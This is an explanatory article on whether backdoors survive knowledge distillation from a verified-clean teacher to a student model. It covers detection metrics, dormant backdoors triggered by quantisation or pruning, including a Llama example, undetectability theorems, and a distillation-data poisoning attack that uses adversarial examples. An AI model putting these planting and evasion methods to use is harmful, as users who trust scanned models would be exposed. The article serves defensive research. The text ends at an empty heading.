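# Detecting backdoors in a distilled student model when its teacher has been verified clean

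## Knowledge distillation, backdoors and how detection is scored

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. It is mainly used to save memory and computing power. For example, a phone that cannot run a very large image classifier can run a student that is nearly as accurate. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

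Suppose a firm is building a phone app to identify plants. It downloads a large image classifier from a public repository, whose backdoor scan found nothing in the model. Using its own images, the firm then distils the classifier into a student model small enough for a phone. Repositories such as Hugging Face increasingly run such scans, and developers often treat a model that has passed as safe to build on (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Taught Well Learned Ill*, the paper that reports this, argues that the student always needs a separate check, even when the images used for distillation are clean.

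### How a student learns from its teacher

An image classifier outputs one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. A training label for a photograph of a BMW gives only the class "car", but a good classifier also gives probabilities for the other classes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that assigns the BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. These ratios carry information about how the classifier generalises, and a student model can learn from them.

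The difficulty is that such small probabilities hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a number called the temperature, written τ here, before applying softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $y_i$ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all classes. If the logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at τ = 1, the ordinary setting, are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. At τ = 5 they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order of the classes stays the same, but the second and third probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

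The student's training usually combines these softened outputs with ordinary labels. In the notation of Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, with the divergence written out in full, the student's loss on one image is

$$L_s = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(a_s, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(y_t \,\|\, y_s)$$

The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, on average, over the distillation data (the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher). The symbols mean the following:

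- $a_s$ is the student's list of logits for the image, and $\hat{y}$ is the label that comes with the image.
- CE is the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the labelled class, at a temperature of 1.
- $y_t$ and $y_s$ are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i y_{t,i}\log(y_{t,i}/y_{s,i})$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part.
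- λ, the distillation weight, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the loss comes from matching the teacher.

Ma and his co-authors list the student's probabilities first. The order above, with the teacher first, is equivalent for training purposes to the cross-entropy with soft targets that Hinton's group used. Softening shrinks the gradients (the signals that adjust the student's weights) by a factor of roughly τ². Multiplying by τ² corrects for this and keeps the balance between the two terms roughly the same when the temperature changes.

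The student trains on labels alone at λ = 0 and on the teacher's outputs alone at λ = 1. Hinton's group generally got its best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher's outputs. Some papers write the loss as cross-entropy plus δ times the distillation term, which is equivalent up to a constant factor when λ = δ/(1 + δ).

Distillation can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton's large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs.

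The method described above is response-based distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's final outputs. In feature-based distillation, the student also matches activations in the teacher's intermediate layers. In relation-based distillation, the student reproduces relationships between examples, such as how close together the teacher places two images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses much the same division.

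The loss depends on the teacher only through its outputs on the distillation data, so the teacher's responses to other images do not directly affect it.

### What counts as a backdoor

Write $f$ for a classifier, $g$ for the operation that adds the trigger to an image, and $t$ for the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, define a backdoored classifier by two conditions, which in this notation are

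$$f(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(g(x)) = t$$

for an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. So the model must classify clean images correctly, and it must assign images with the trigger to the target class. In the experiments of Ma's group, for instance, the trigger is a white square that covers about 1% of the picture, and the attacker wants a deer with the square in the corner to come out as a frog. Deer is then the source class, the class whose triggered images the model misreads. Other attacks aim at images of every class. The trigger need not be a patch, either: it can be a faint overlay, a reflection, a slight warping of the whole picture or a change in contrast.

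No real model meets the two conditions on every image, so researchers measure how often a model meets each one. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. The thresholds for calling an attack successful are conventions. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) requires an attack success rate above 90% and a clean accuracy within one percentage point of an honestly trained model's.

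A high attack success rate can mislead in two ways. First, if the triggered test set includes images that already belong to the target class, a perfect model with no backdoor scores above zero (10% with ten equally common classes). Evaluators usually leave those images out. The second problem, which is harder to spot, is that a trigger may exploit a weakness nobody planted. Many neural networks have a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed pattern that makes an untampered model misclassify most inputs. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that many earlier attacks on distillation relied largely on such patterns, which also fooled benign models. A student's attack success rate should therefore be compared with a clean model's rate on the same trigger, since 95% in the student is poor evidence of a backdoor if the clean model scores 90%.

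### Why distillation looked like a cure

Researchers have long thought of distillation as a defence. Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, proposed distilling a suspect model on clean, unlabelled data and using the student in its place. They reasoned that a trigger such as a white square in a particular corner almost never occurs in clean photographs, so the distillation data contain no image that sets off the backdoor. The backdoored teacher therefore answers these images normally, and the distillation loss trains the student to match those answers.

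There is strong evidence that backdoors with ordinary triggers rarely pass from teacher to student when the distillation data is clean. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested ten different backdoors by distilling each poisoned teacher on 10,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and none of the backdoors carried over. Liu's group tried four attacks designed to be hard to detect, on two datasets and under several conditions, including a student with a different architecture from its teacher's. The attack success rate fell from 79–99% in the teachers to 0.1–3.5% in the students.

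*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent and largest test, which used ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, two sizes of a common image network.

| Attack | Kind of trigger | Attack success rate, teacher | Attack success rate, student |
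| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | small patch | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blend | faint overlay | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Refool | reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% |

With a thousand classes, a model guessing at random would choose the target class 0.1% of the time, so for three of the four attacks there is no backdoor left to detect. The students also kept almost all of their clean accuracy. The same reasoning seems to hold for language models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* reports that existing backdoors largely fail to transfer because attackers have chosen trigger words that rarely appear in ordinary text.

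A similar argument led people to presume that distillation from a clean teacher was safe even if the data were poisoned, as Ma et al. explain. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of deer with a white square to the distillation data and labels them "frog". A model trained only on the labels will learn to classify images with the square as frogs. A student is also trained to match the teacher's outputs, and a clean teacher still classifies these pictures as deer. The two terms of the loss therefore conflict, and the false label's influence falls as the distillation weight λ rises, reaching zero at λ = 1.

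Both arguments are sound for the cases they describe, but neither is a proof. A 2015 experiment by Hinton's group gives reason for caution. They removed every example of the digit 3 from the distillation data and trained a student on the rest. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and it missed only 14 after the researchers adjusted one constant in its output layer. The teacher's outputs on the other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. A student can therefore acquire a behaviour without training on any input that elicits it, provided the teacher's outputs on other inputs carry traces of it. Ordinary backdoors seem to leave few such traces, since otherwise the figures in the table would be higher. But an attacker can leave them deliberately, and *BackWeak* describes an attack that works through slight shifts in the teacher's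 outputs on clean images. Even so, it concludes that backdoors in classifiers survive distillation only precariously when the attacker does not know the victim's data and settings.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues still describe it as a common belief that distillation removes backdoors, but exceptions go back several years. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) presented backdoors designed to survive distillation. In 2023, Hong's group tested data-free distillation, in which the student trains on synthetic or unrelated images because the original data are unavailable, and found that it passed on between three and eight of their ten triggers with success rates above 90%. The protection also depends on the kind of distillation. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues uploaded a backdoored classifier to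 Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and compressed it by feature-based distillation, and the student still had the backdoor. Lee's group and Liu's group succeeded with triggers that already occur in clean images, so the premise of the 2020 argument does not hold for their attacks.

### How to score a detector

If distillation does not reliably remove backdoors, they have to be detected. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) sorts defences by what they work on, which gives three families of detectors. The first examines the training data (here, the distillation data) for images that an attacker has tampered with. The second examines each input while the model is in use and tries to catch those that carry a trigger. The third examines the model itself for signs of a backdoor.

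A detector's true-positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good items it flags. An item is an image when the detector examines data or inputs, and a whole model when it examines models, so the same false-positive rate can have very different consequences. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate screens 50,000 distillation images, the firm loses up to 500 good ones, which it can probably spare. If it screens models at that rate, one clean student in a hundred fails the check.

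Most detectors give each item a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms. Papers often report the AUC, which *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) explains as the probability that a backdoor sample gets a higher score than a clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The same paper reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of backdoor samples, but notes that it is difficult in practice to set a threshold that catches exactly 95%. The AUC avoids this problem by averaging over all thresholds, but a firm has to choose a single threshold to use the detector.

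The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a repository has 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector would flag nine of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. The backdoored model it missed would be released with a clean result.

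Published error rates for detectors often don't hold when other laboratories test them. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran three widely used detectors on public benchmark models that almost certainly had no backdoors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for a small trigger-like pattern, gave far more false alarms than its inventors had reported. Users could dismiss many of these by looking at the patterns it found, but that takes a person's time. The other two detectors kept their false-positive rates low.

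The way a model was trained can alone cause a false alarm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that measures how further training has changed a model's weights, with a threshold set from clean models. Two of six clean models crossed that threshold only because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, none of the six crossed it, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Distillation also differs from training on labels alone, so a firm can best estimate how often a detector will wrongly flag its student by testing the detector on other students, distilled in the same way from data and a teacher that the firm has good reason to trust.

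## What it means to verify a teacher as clean

What counts as a good reason to trust a teacher depends on what "clean" means, and people use the word for three different claims.

- A teacher is clean by provenance if its developers trained it honestly on sound data and the person relying on it knows this.
- A teacher is clean in behaviour if it gives no backdoor response to any trigger.
- A teacher is clean by test if the detectors that somebody ran on it raised no alarm.

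Users mostly care about a model's behaviour, but nobody can directly check that it is clean. Calling it clean first requires a limit on what counts as a trigger. Pasting a photograph of a frog over a deer makes any good classifier label the image "frog", so a trigger must leave the true class obvious to a person. Even with this limit, there are far too many triggers to test. A patch of three pixels by three in one corner of a colour picture can take 256²⁷ forms, or about 10⁶⁵. Anyone who calls a model's behaviour clean has therefore inferred this from the model's history or from a limited set of tests.

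### How the three claims come apart

Honest training on sound data does not guarantee clean behaviour. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that "natural backdoors", patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them, are common in untampered models. It reports that they are no less dangerous than planted backdoors, because an attacker who finds one can use it in the same way, though they are not backdoors in the strict sense. It also found that existing defences, which concentrate on planted backdoors, are largely ineffective against them.

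Clean models can also fail their tests. Some, for example, were flagged only because they had been trained at a low learning rate.

The opposite error, passing a backdoored model as clean, is more serious. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on five image classifiers with working backdoors. The classifiers assigned 87% of triggered satellite images to the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five classifiers, but the attacker's class was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE, which also tries to reconstruct a trigger, flagged none.

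Finally, a model can behave cleanly when delivered and still contain a dormant backdoor, which becomes active only after a later step. Until then, the model answers correctly even when the input contains the trigger.

A buyer who downloads a model gets its weights and perhaps a scan report. The buyer can run further detectors to establish that the model is clean by test, but has only the seller's word for how it was trained. A hosting platform is in much the same position, with many more models to check. Chen and colleagues note that platforms typically offer detection but rarely repair, because they lack the data and computing power. A laboratory that trained the teacher itself can establish provenance if it controlled the data, code and random numbers used in training. But it may know exactly what data it collected from the web without knowing that all of it was sound, and, like the buyer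 and the platform, it cannot establish clean behaviour.

### From a clean teacher to a clean student

Developers who check the teacher and skip the student are relying on an argument like this one, usually without spelling it out:

1. The teacher is clean.
2. The distillation data are clean.
3. The student learns only what the teacher does on those data.
4. So the student is clean.

Even if the teacher is clean, an attacker can make the second premise false by poisoning the distillation data. The third premise is weaker still, because it fails even without an attacker.

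Because the loss involves only the distillation data, what the student does with any other input depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the details of its training. Suppose the teacher outputs 0 for every number and the distillation data are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. A student that computes x(x − 1)(x − 2) matches the teacher on all three but outputs 6 when x is 3. Neural networks usually generalise much more sensibly than this, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

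In practice, students differ from their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students could make very different predictions from their teachers even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, where both networks had the same architecture, adding synthetic images to the distillation data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate on the test set. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often students chose the same class as teachers of the same design, and agreement was always below 100%. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distilling language models introduces systematic distortions, however good the teacher is.

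Scattered disagreement of this kind is not a backdoor, since it involves no trigger and no target class. But it invalidates the argument, because the teacher's correct answers to triggered images no longer guarantee that the student will answer them correctly. Hinton's student, which recognised threes without being trained on any, is another exception to the third premise.

How much this matters depends on what "clean" means in the first premise. If the teacher is clean by provenance, nobody has shaped its outputs to steer a student. With sound data and a training run that nobody tampered with, the student is clean by provenance too, although it may have natural backdoors, including some that its teacher lacks. If the teacher is clean only in behaviour, it may have a dormant backdoor. If it is clean only by test, it may have a dormant backdoor or an active one that the detectors missed.

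### Checked models that changed afterwards

Several routine steps besides distillation come between a model's release and its use. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning removes some of them, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. For each step, researchers have demonstrated backdoors that stay dormant until it is applied.

In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that makes it answer in Chinese when the prompt contains a certain phrase.

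| State of the model | Answers in Chinese, with the phrase | Answers in Chinese, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 0% | 0% |
| After 4-bit quantisation (NF4) | 95% | 0% |
| After pruning the smallest 20% of weights | 96% | 1% |

Even a buyer who knew the exact trigger and tried it on the released model would have found nothing. The one possible warning sign was that the released model's benchmark scores averaged about 91% of the original's. A second model with the same backdoor kept 97%, and a buyer would need the original's scores to notice either loss. Across four models, 13 transformations and three kinds of hidden behaviour, the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time in 137 of 156 settings.

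The effect also occurs outside large language models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that almost never works at 32-bit precision but works far more often after 8-bit quantisation. In most of the architectures tested, removing 10% of the weights activated a similar backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data produced the working backdoors in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, raising the attack success rate from 0.01% to 87%. The low initial rate is less meaningful than it seems, because the model had not yet learned to classify satellite images. Its accuracy was about 2% on a task with 45 classes, no better than guessing.

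These precedents do not show that distillation can do the same, and Jin's group leave that question to future work. Quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning all start from the tampered weights, whereas a student usually has new weights and receives only outputs from the teacher. The precedents do show that a test result applies to the model in the form that was tested. Zhan and colleagues therefore urge developers to evaluate models in the form they will deploy. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain.

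### How much a passed test is worth

A passed test is still evidence, and its strength depends on what the detector can find. Take the invented repository from the earlier example again, where 1% of models have a backdoor and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, but give it 100,000 models. Of the 1,000 backdoored models, 100 pass. Of the 99,000 clean models, 94,050 pass. The probability that a model has a backdoor, given that it passed, is therefore

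$$\frac{100}{100 + 94{,}050} \approx 0.11\%$$

The pass has lowered the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, which is a real gain.

Now suppose that all the backdoors are dormant and that the detector flags such models at the same 5% rate as clean ones. Then 950 of the 1,000 pass, and the probability that a passing model is backdoored is 950/(950 + 94,050), or exactly 1%. This is the same as before the test, so the buyer learns nothing from the result. Adding a second detector with the same limitation would not help.

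A mixture of ordinary and dormant backdoors is more realistic. If half are dormant, 50 of the 500 ordinary ones and 475 of the 500 dormant ones pass. A model that passes then has about a 0.56% chance of being backdoored. Screening also raises the dormant share of the remaining backdoors from half to about nine in ten.

The limited evidence from Jin and colleagues fits the pessimistic case. Neural Cleanse and DECREE flagged none of ten clean models and none of five with dormant backdoors. But the sample is so small that a detector that catches 45% of such backdoored models would still miss all five about one time in twenty. CLIP-Inspector, a more specialised detector, flagged all five attacked models from the CLIP family of image encoders, so the attack does not evade every detector.

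### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no detector can make a pass conclusive, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their setting, a client pays somebody else to train a classifier. A malicious trainer returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key that lets the trainer change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their results depend on how much of the model the inspector can see.

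| Inspector's access | Models covered | What no efficient algorithm can do | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Any classifier | Find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine units | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
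| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one | Sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem, is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, so the result for queries is very general. An inspector who reads the weights might still notice that kind of backdoor, because its design does not hide the mechanism, but could not find an input that triggers it.

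The full-access results cover far fewer models. In the Fourier case, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and data and still receive a backdoored model. A laboratory that wants to vouch for a model's provenance therefore has to control the randomness as well.

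*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these full-access proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution. Nobody knows such a distribution for a pre-trained model, so the proofs do not apply to the kind of teacher a firm would download. Other work covers neural networks in general, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. This technique still takes far too much computation to use in practice.

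Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended full-access undetectability to deep networks, even against an inspector with unlimited computing power, up to a small margin of error. But the first layer must be random and frozen, and the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than sending triggered images to a target class. They also report a weakness in the 2022 result for Fourier features. Someone without the key can find misleading inputs more effectively than someone using it, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

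### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Given these results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked an easier question in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They used a game to study whether a defender who has a complete description of the model and one particular input can tell if that input is the trigger.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a function *f* from some class of functions.
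2. A trigger *x\** comes from that distribution at random.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x\** but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could make the two cases look identical.

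A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class, and otherwise cannot count on doing so. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels.

The defender's winning strategy is a kind of distillation. The defender labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function, fits a new function to them, and uses it to predict the output for the input being checked. Because ε is small, most samples contain no input on which *f* and *f\** differ, so the new function's prediction usually matches the output of *f*. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. In the proof, the chance of error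 is at most about 15*d*ε. For *d* = 100 and ε = one in a million, that is 0.15%. For *d* = 10 million, which is plausible for a neural network, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee.

This strategy also takes exponential time. Whether an efficient defender can succeed depends on the class of functions. Christiano and co-authors show that efficient defence is possible for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and for some that it can't. Efficient defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, because an attacker can then scramble the function so that its description doesn't reveal the backdoor.

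Another response to the 2022 result is to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible with query access alone, if the true labels follow a sufficiently regular mathematical pattern. Distilling a suspect teacher on clean data also aims to remove backdoors, but there is no proof that it does.

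### Why the theorems leave the student's case open

In the theorems on undetectability and in Christiano's game, the defender receives a finished model from the attacker. A firm that distils its own student is in a much stronger position because it chooses the student's architecture and initial weights, generates the random numbers, runs the training, and holds both the distillation data and the teacher. The 2022 constructions are still a reason to doubt any scan of the teacher, but an outside attacker cannot apply them to the student directly, because they require control over the model or over the randomness of its training.

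The theorem about queries is reassuring for distillation. If nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored teacher and the original differ, the firm's clean photographs will almost certainly not include one. The firm then trains the same student as it would from the original, assuming that the two teachers agree on the softened probabilities as well as the classes, and that the student matches only outputs. A backdoor that does reach the student through clean data has to alter the teacher's outputs on ordinary images. A detector could in principle find these changes, but the firm has no clean copy of the teacher for comparison.

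Christiano's game does not cover dormant backdoors, because its rules require the backdoored function to give the wrong answer at the trigger, and a teacher with a dormant backdoor gives the right one. The defender would win by default, even though the student would misclassify the same input. The game also uses a random trigger, which is unrealistic because an attacker who builds a teacher can choose whatever trigger works best.

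A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) comes closer to the student's case. It concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training on those examples amounts to learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Kaneko explains that the earlier impossibility results are consistent with this theorem because their attackers tamper with the randomness or the weights, or choose the function outright.

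For a student trained on poisoned distillation data, the theorem rules out a trigger rule that is easy to plant but impossible to reconstruct. To reconstruct the rule, however, the firm would need to know which of its images contain the trigger, and finding them is most of the difficulty. The theorem also doesn't cover detecting whether a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply when the backdoor comes from a teacher's outputs on clean images, because it requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor, including those with the trigger.

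Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might be enough to overcome obfuscation. In their impossibility proof, a defender who held the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. They call for research on versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was built. A firm that has kept its teacher, its distillation data and a record of the training run has much of that information about its student.

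## A clean teacher with poisoned distillation data

A firm has the strongest case for not checking its student when it knows from the teacher's provenance that the teacher is clean. Suppose a trusted laboratory trained the plant classifier on sound data, kept a complete record of the run, and published the model. The teacher then has no backdoor, active or dormant, for the student to inherit. But the firm's own photographs cover too few species, so it adds pictures from a public collection that anyone can contribute to. An attacker could therefore control some of the pictures and labels used for distillation, but nothing else.

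*How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reported that this can be enough, and presented its attack as the first to succeed with a clean teacher. Posted in April 2025, it is the first version of *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, the paper by Ma's group that the student's loss function above comes from. It used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and only one family of networks. The latest version adds a small part of ImageNet and a second family of networks. All the figures below come from the latest version.

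### How a clean teacher overrules a false label

At a temperature of 1, a short calculation gives the output that would make the student's loss as small as possible on a triggered deer with the false label "frog". The divergence KL(y_t ‖ y_s) is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher. The two terms of the loss therefore merge into one:

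$$L_s = -\sum_i \left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_i + \lambda\, y_{t,i}\right]\log y_{s,i} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the numbers in the brackets:

$$y_{s,i} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_i + \lambda\, y_{t,i}$$

So the student's best output is a weighted average of the label and the teacher's output. The table shows the probability of "frog" in that average when the label is "frog". The teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.02 in the middle column, where it classifies the deer correctly, and 0.90 in the last column, where it misclassifies the picture.

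| Distillation weight λ | Student's "frog" probability, teacher gives 0.02 | Student's "frog" probability, teacher gives 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, the teacher's predictions largely override false labels when the distillation weight is high. At λ = 0.9, the student's best answer is still clearly "deer". But if the teacher gives "deer" a probability of 0.95, the false label becomes the best answer whenever λ is below about 0.52. Below 0.5, this happens however confident the teacher is, because the label has more than half the total weight. A firm that weights labels and teacher equally therefore gets almost no protection from the teacher's predictions.

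The formula treats each picture separately, whereas a real student uses the same weights for all of them and may not reach the best output on any. At higher temperatures the best output has no such simple form, except at λ = 1, where it is still the teacher's own output. The experiments still show the expected pattern. When Ma and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with triggered pictures and false labels, the attack success rate on the student was close to 100% at λ = 0 and fell to nearly zero as the teacher's share of the loss grew. On CIFAR-100 it fell from above 80% to nearly zero. The common belief that a clean teacher protects the student is therefore correct for this kind of poisoning when λ is high.

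### Pictures that the teacher misreads

The last column of the table shows a case where the teacher does not protect the student. If the teacher itself outputs "frog" for a picture of a deer, both terms of the loss push the student towards "frog", so changing λ makes little difference.

A clean teacher can still misclassify pictures that have been altered so slightly that a person may not notice. Almost all neural networks have these adversarial examples, and, as with natural backdoors, honest training on sound data does not prevent them. Ma and colleagues exploited this weakness by poisoning the distillation data with pictures that carry the trigger and that the clean teacher misreads as the target class.

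The teacher misclassifies these pictures because of the alteration, not the trigger, and it still classifies a deer with only the white square as a deer. But the student trains on pictures that have both features, so two rules fit its data. It can answer "frog" when the alteration is present, as the teacher does, or when the white square is present, which is a backdoor. The backdoor can easily be the simpler rule to learn because the square looks the same in every poisoned picture. To find out which rule a student had learned, the researchers put the square on test pictures without the alteration.

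A student with this backdoor can match its teacher on every picture in the distillation data, including the poisoned ones, and still differ from it on a deer with a white square. A clean teacher guarantees a clean student only if the student copies it perfectly on all inputs, and the attacker deliberately exploits this gap. No audit of the teacher, however thorough, could reveal the backdoor, because it exists only in the student.

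Two obvious precautions also fail, because the teacher itself gives the false answer on the poisoned pictures. If a firm discards all the labels and trains at λ = 1, the student still learns from that false answer. Comparing each label with the teacher's answer and inspecting the pictures on which they differ would expose much ordinary label poisoning, since a clean teacher still classifies the triggered deer as a deer, but in this attack the label and the teacher's answer agree.

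### Results on CIFAR

The attack's success rate stayed above about 80% on CIFAR-10 and above 70% on CIFAR-100 at every distillation weight from 0 to 1. Students distilled on clean CIFAR-10 data assigned only 3–4% of deer images with the white-square trigger to the target class, so the square alone does not explain the attack's success.

The outcome depended heavily on how the pictures had been altered. Ma and colleagues tried eleven known ways of making adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

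| Alteration to the poisoned pictures | Attack success rate, λ = 0.5 | Attack success rate, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean distillation data) | 4% | 3% |
| The six most successful methods | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| Changes spread over small regions (PIFGSM++) | 76% | 83% |
| Very few pixels changed (OnePixel) | 82% | 56% |
| A single-step change (FGSM) | 68% | 24% |
| Pixels moved around (Pixle) | 45% | 24% |
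| A change kept as small as possible (CW) | 13% | 6% |

The method in the last row barely beat the clean baseline. The researchers suggest that some methods failed because the teacher's wrong answer was less stable, and that in some cases the alteration was easier to learn than the trigger, so the student relied on the alteration, which was missing from the test pictures. This fits the account of two competing rules, although it is an explanation after the fact. Several of the weaker methods also did much worse at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the false labels probably helped implant the backdoor, as they would in ordinary poisoning.

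A separate experiment varied the number of poisoned pictures by replacing different fractions of the source class, deer. Replacing 500 deer pictures (10% of the class and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) gave an attack success rate of about 75%. Replacing all of them raised the rate above 95%, though most of the increase came from the first 60%. Clean accuracy stayed near 75% throughout.

The result for 10% is more informative than the one for 100%. At 100%, no ordinary deer remain in the data, so a student might call any deer a frog, with or without the white square, and this would look like a working trigger in the attack success rate. Overall accuracy would reveal the problem only weakly, since deer make up a tenth of the test pictures. At 10%, 4,500 ordinary deer remain, which gives the student training examples for distinguishing deer with the square from deer without it. The main experiments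 used 100% but added the poisoned pictures to the clean ones. That implies about 5,000 poisoned pictures out of 55,000, or 9%, which is a lot for an outsider to slip into a dataset.

The attack success rate stayed between 99% and 100% across eight versions of the student, which ranged from 11.17 million parameters down to 3.01 million. A firm that distils to save memory therefore cannot rely on compression to remove the backdoor.

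The students distilled on clean data reached only 74–77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where well-trained networks of this design exceed 90%. Students poisoned by the two most successful methods reached 79–82%. There is no obvious reason for poisoning to make a student more accurate, so the runs may have differed in some other way. Such a difference doesn't explain why the attack success rate rose from 4% to 99%, but a fully trained student might pick up the backdoor more or less readily than these students did.

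### Results on ImageNet

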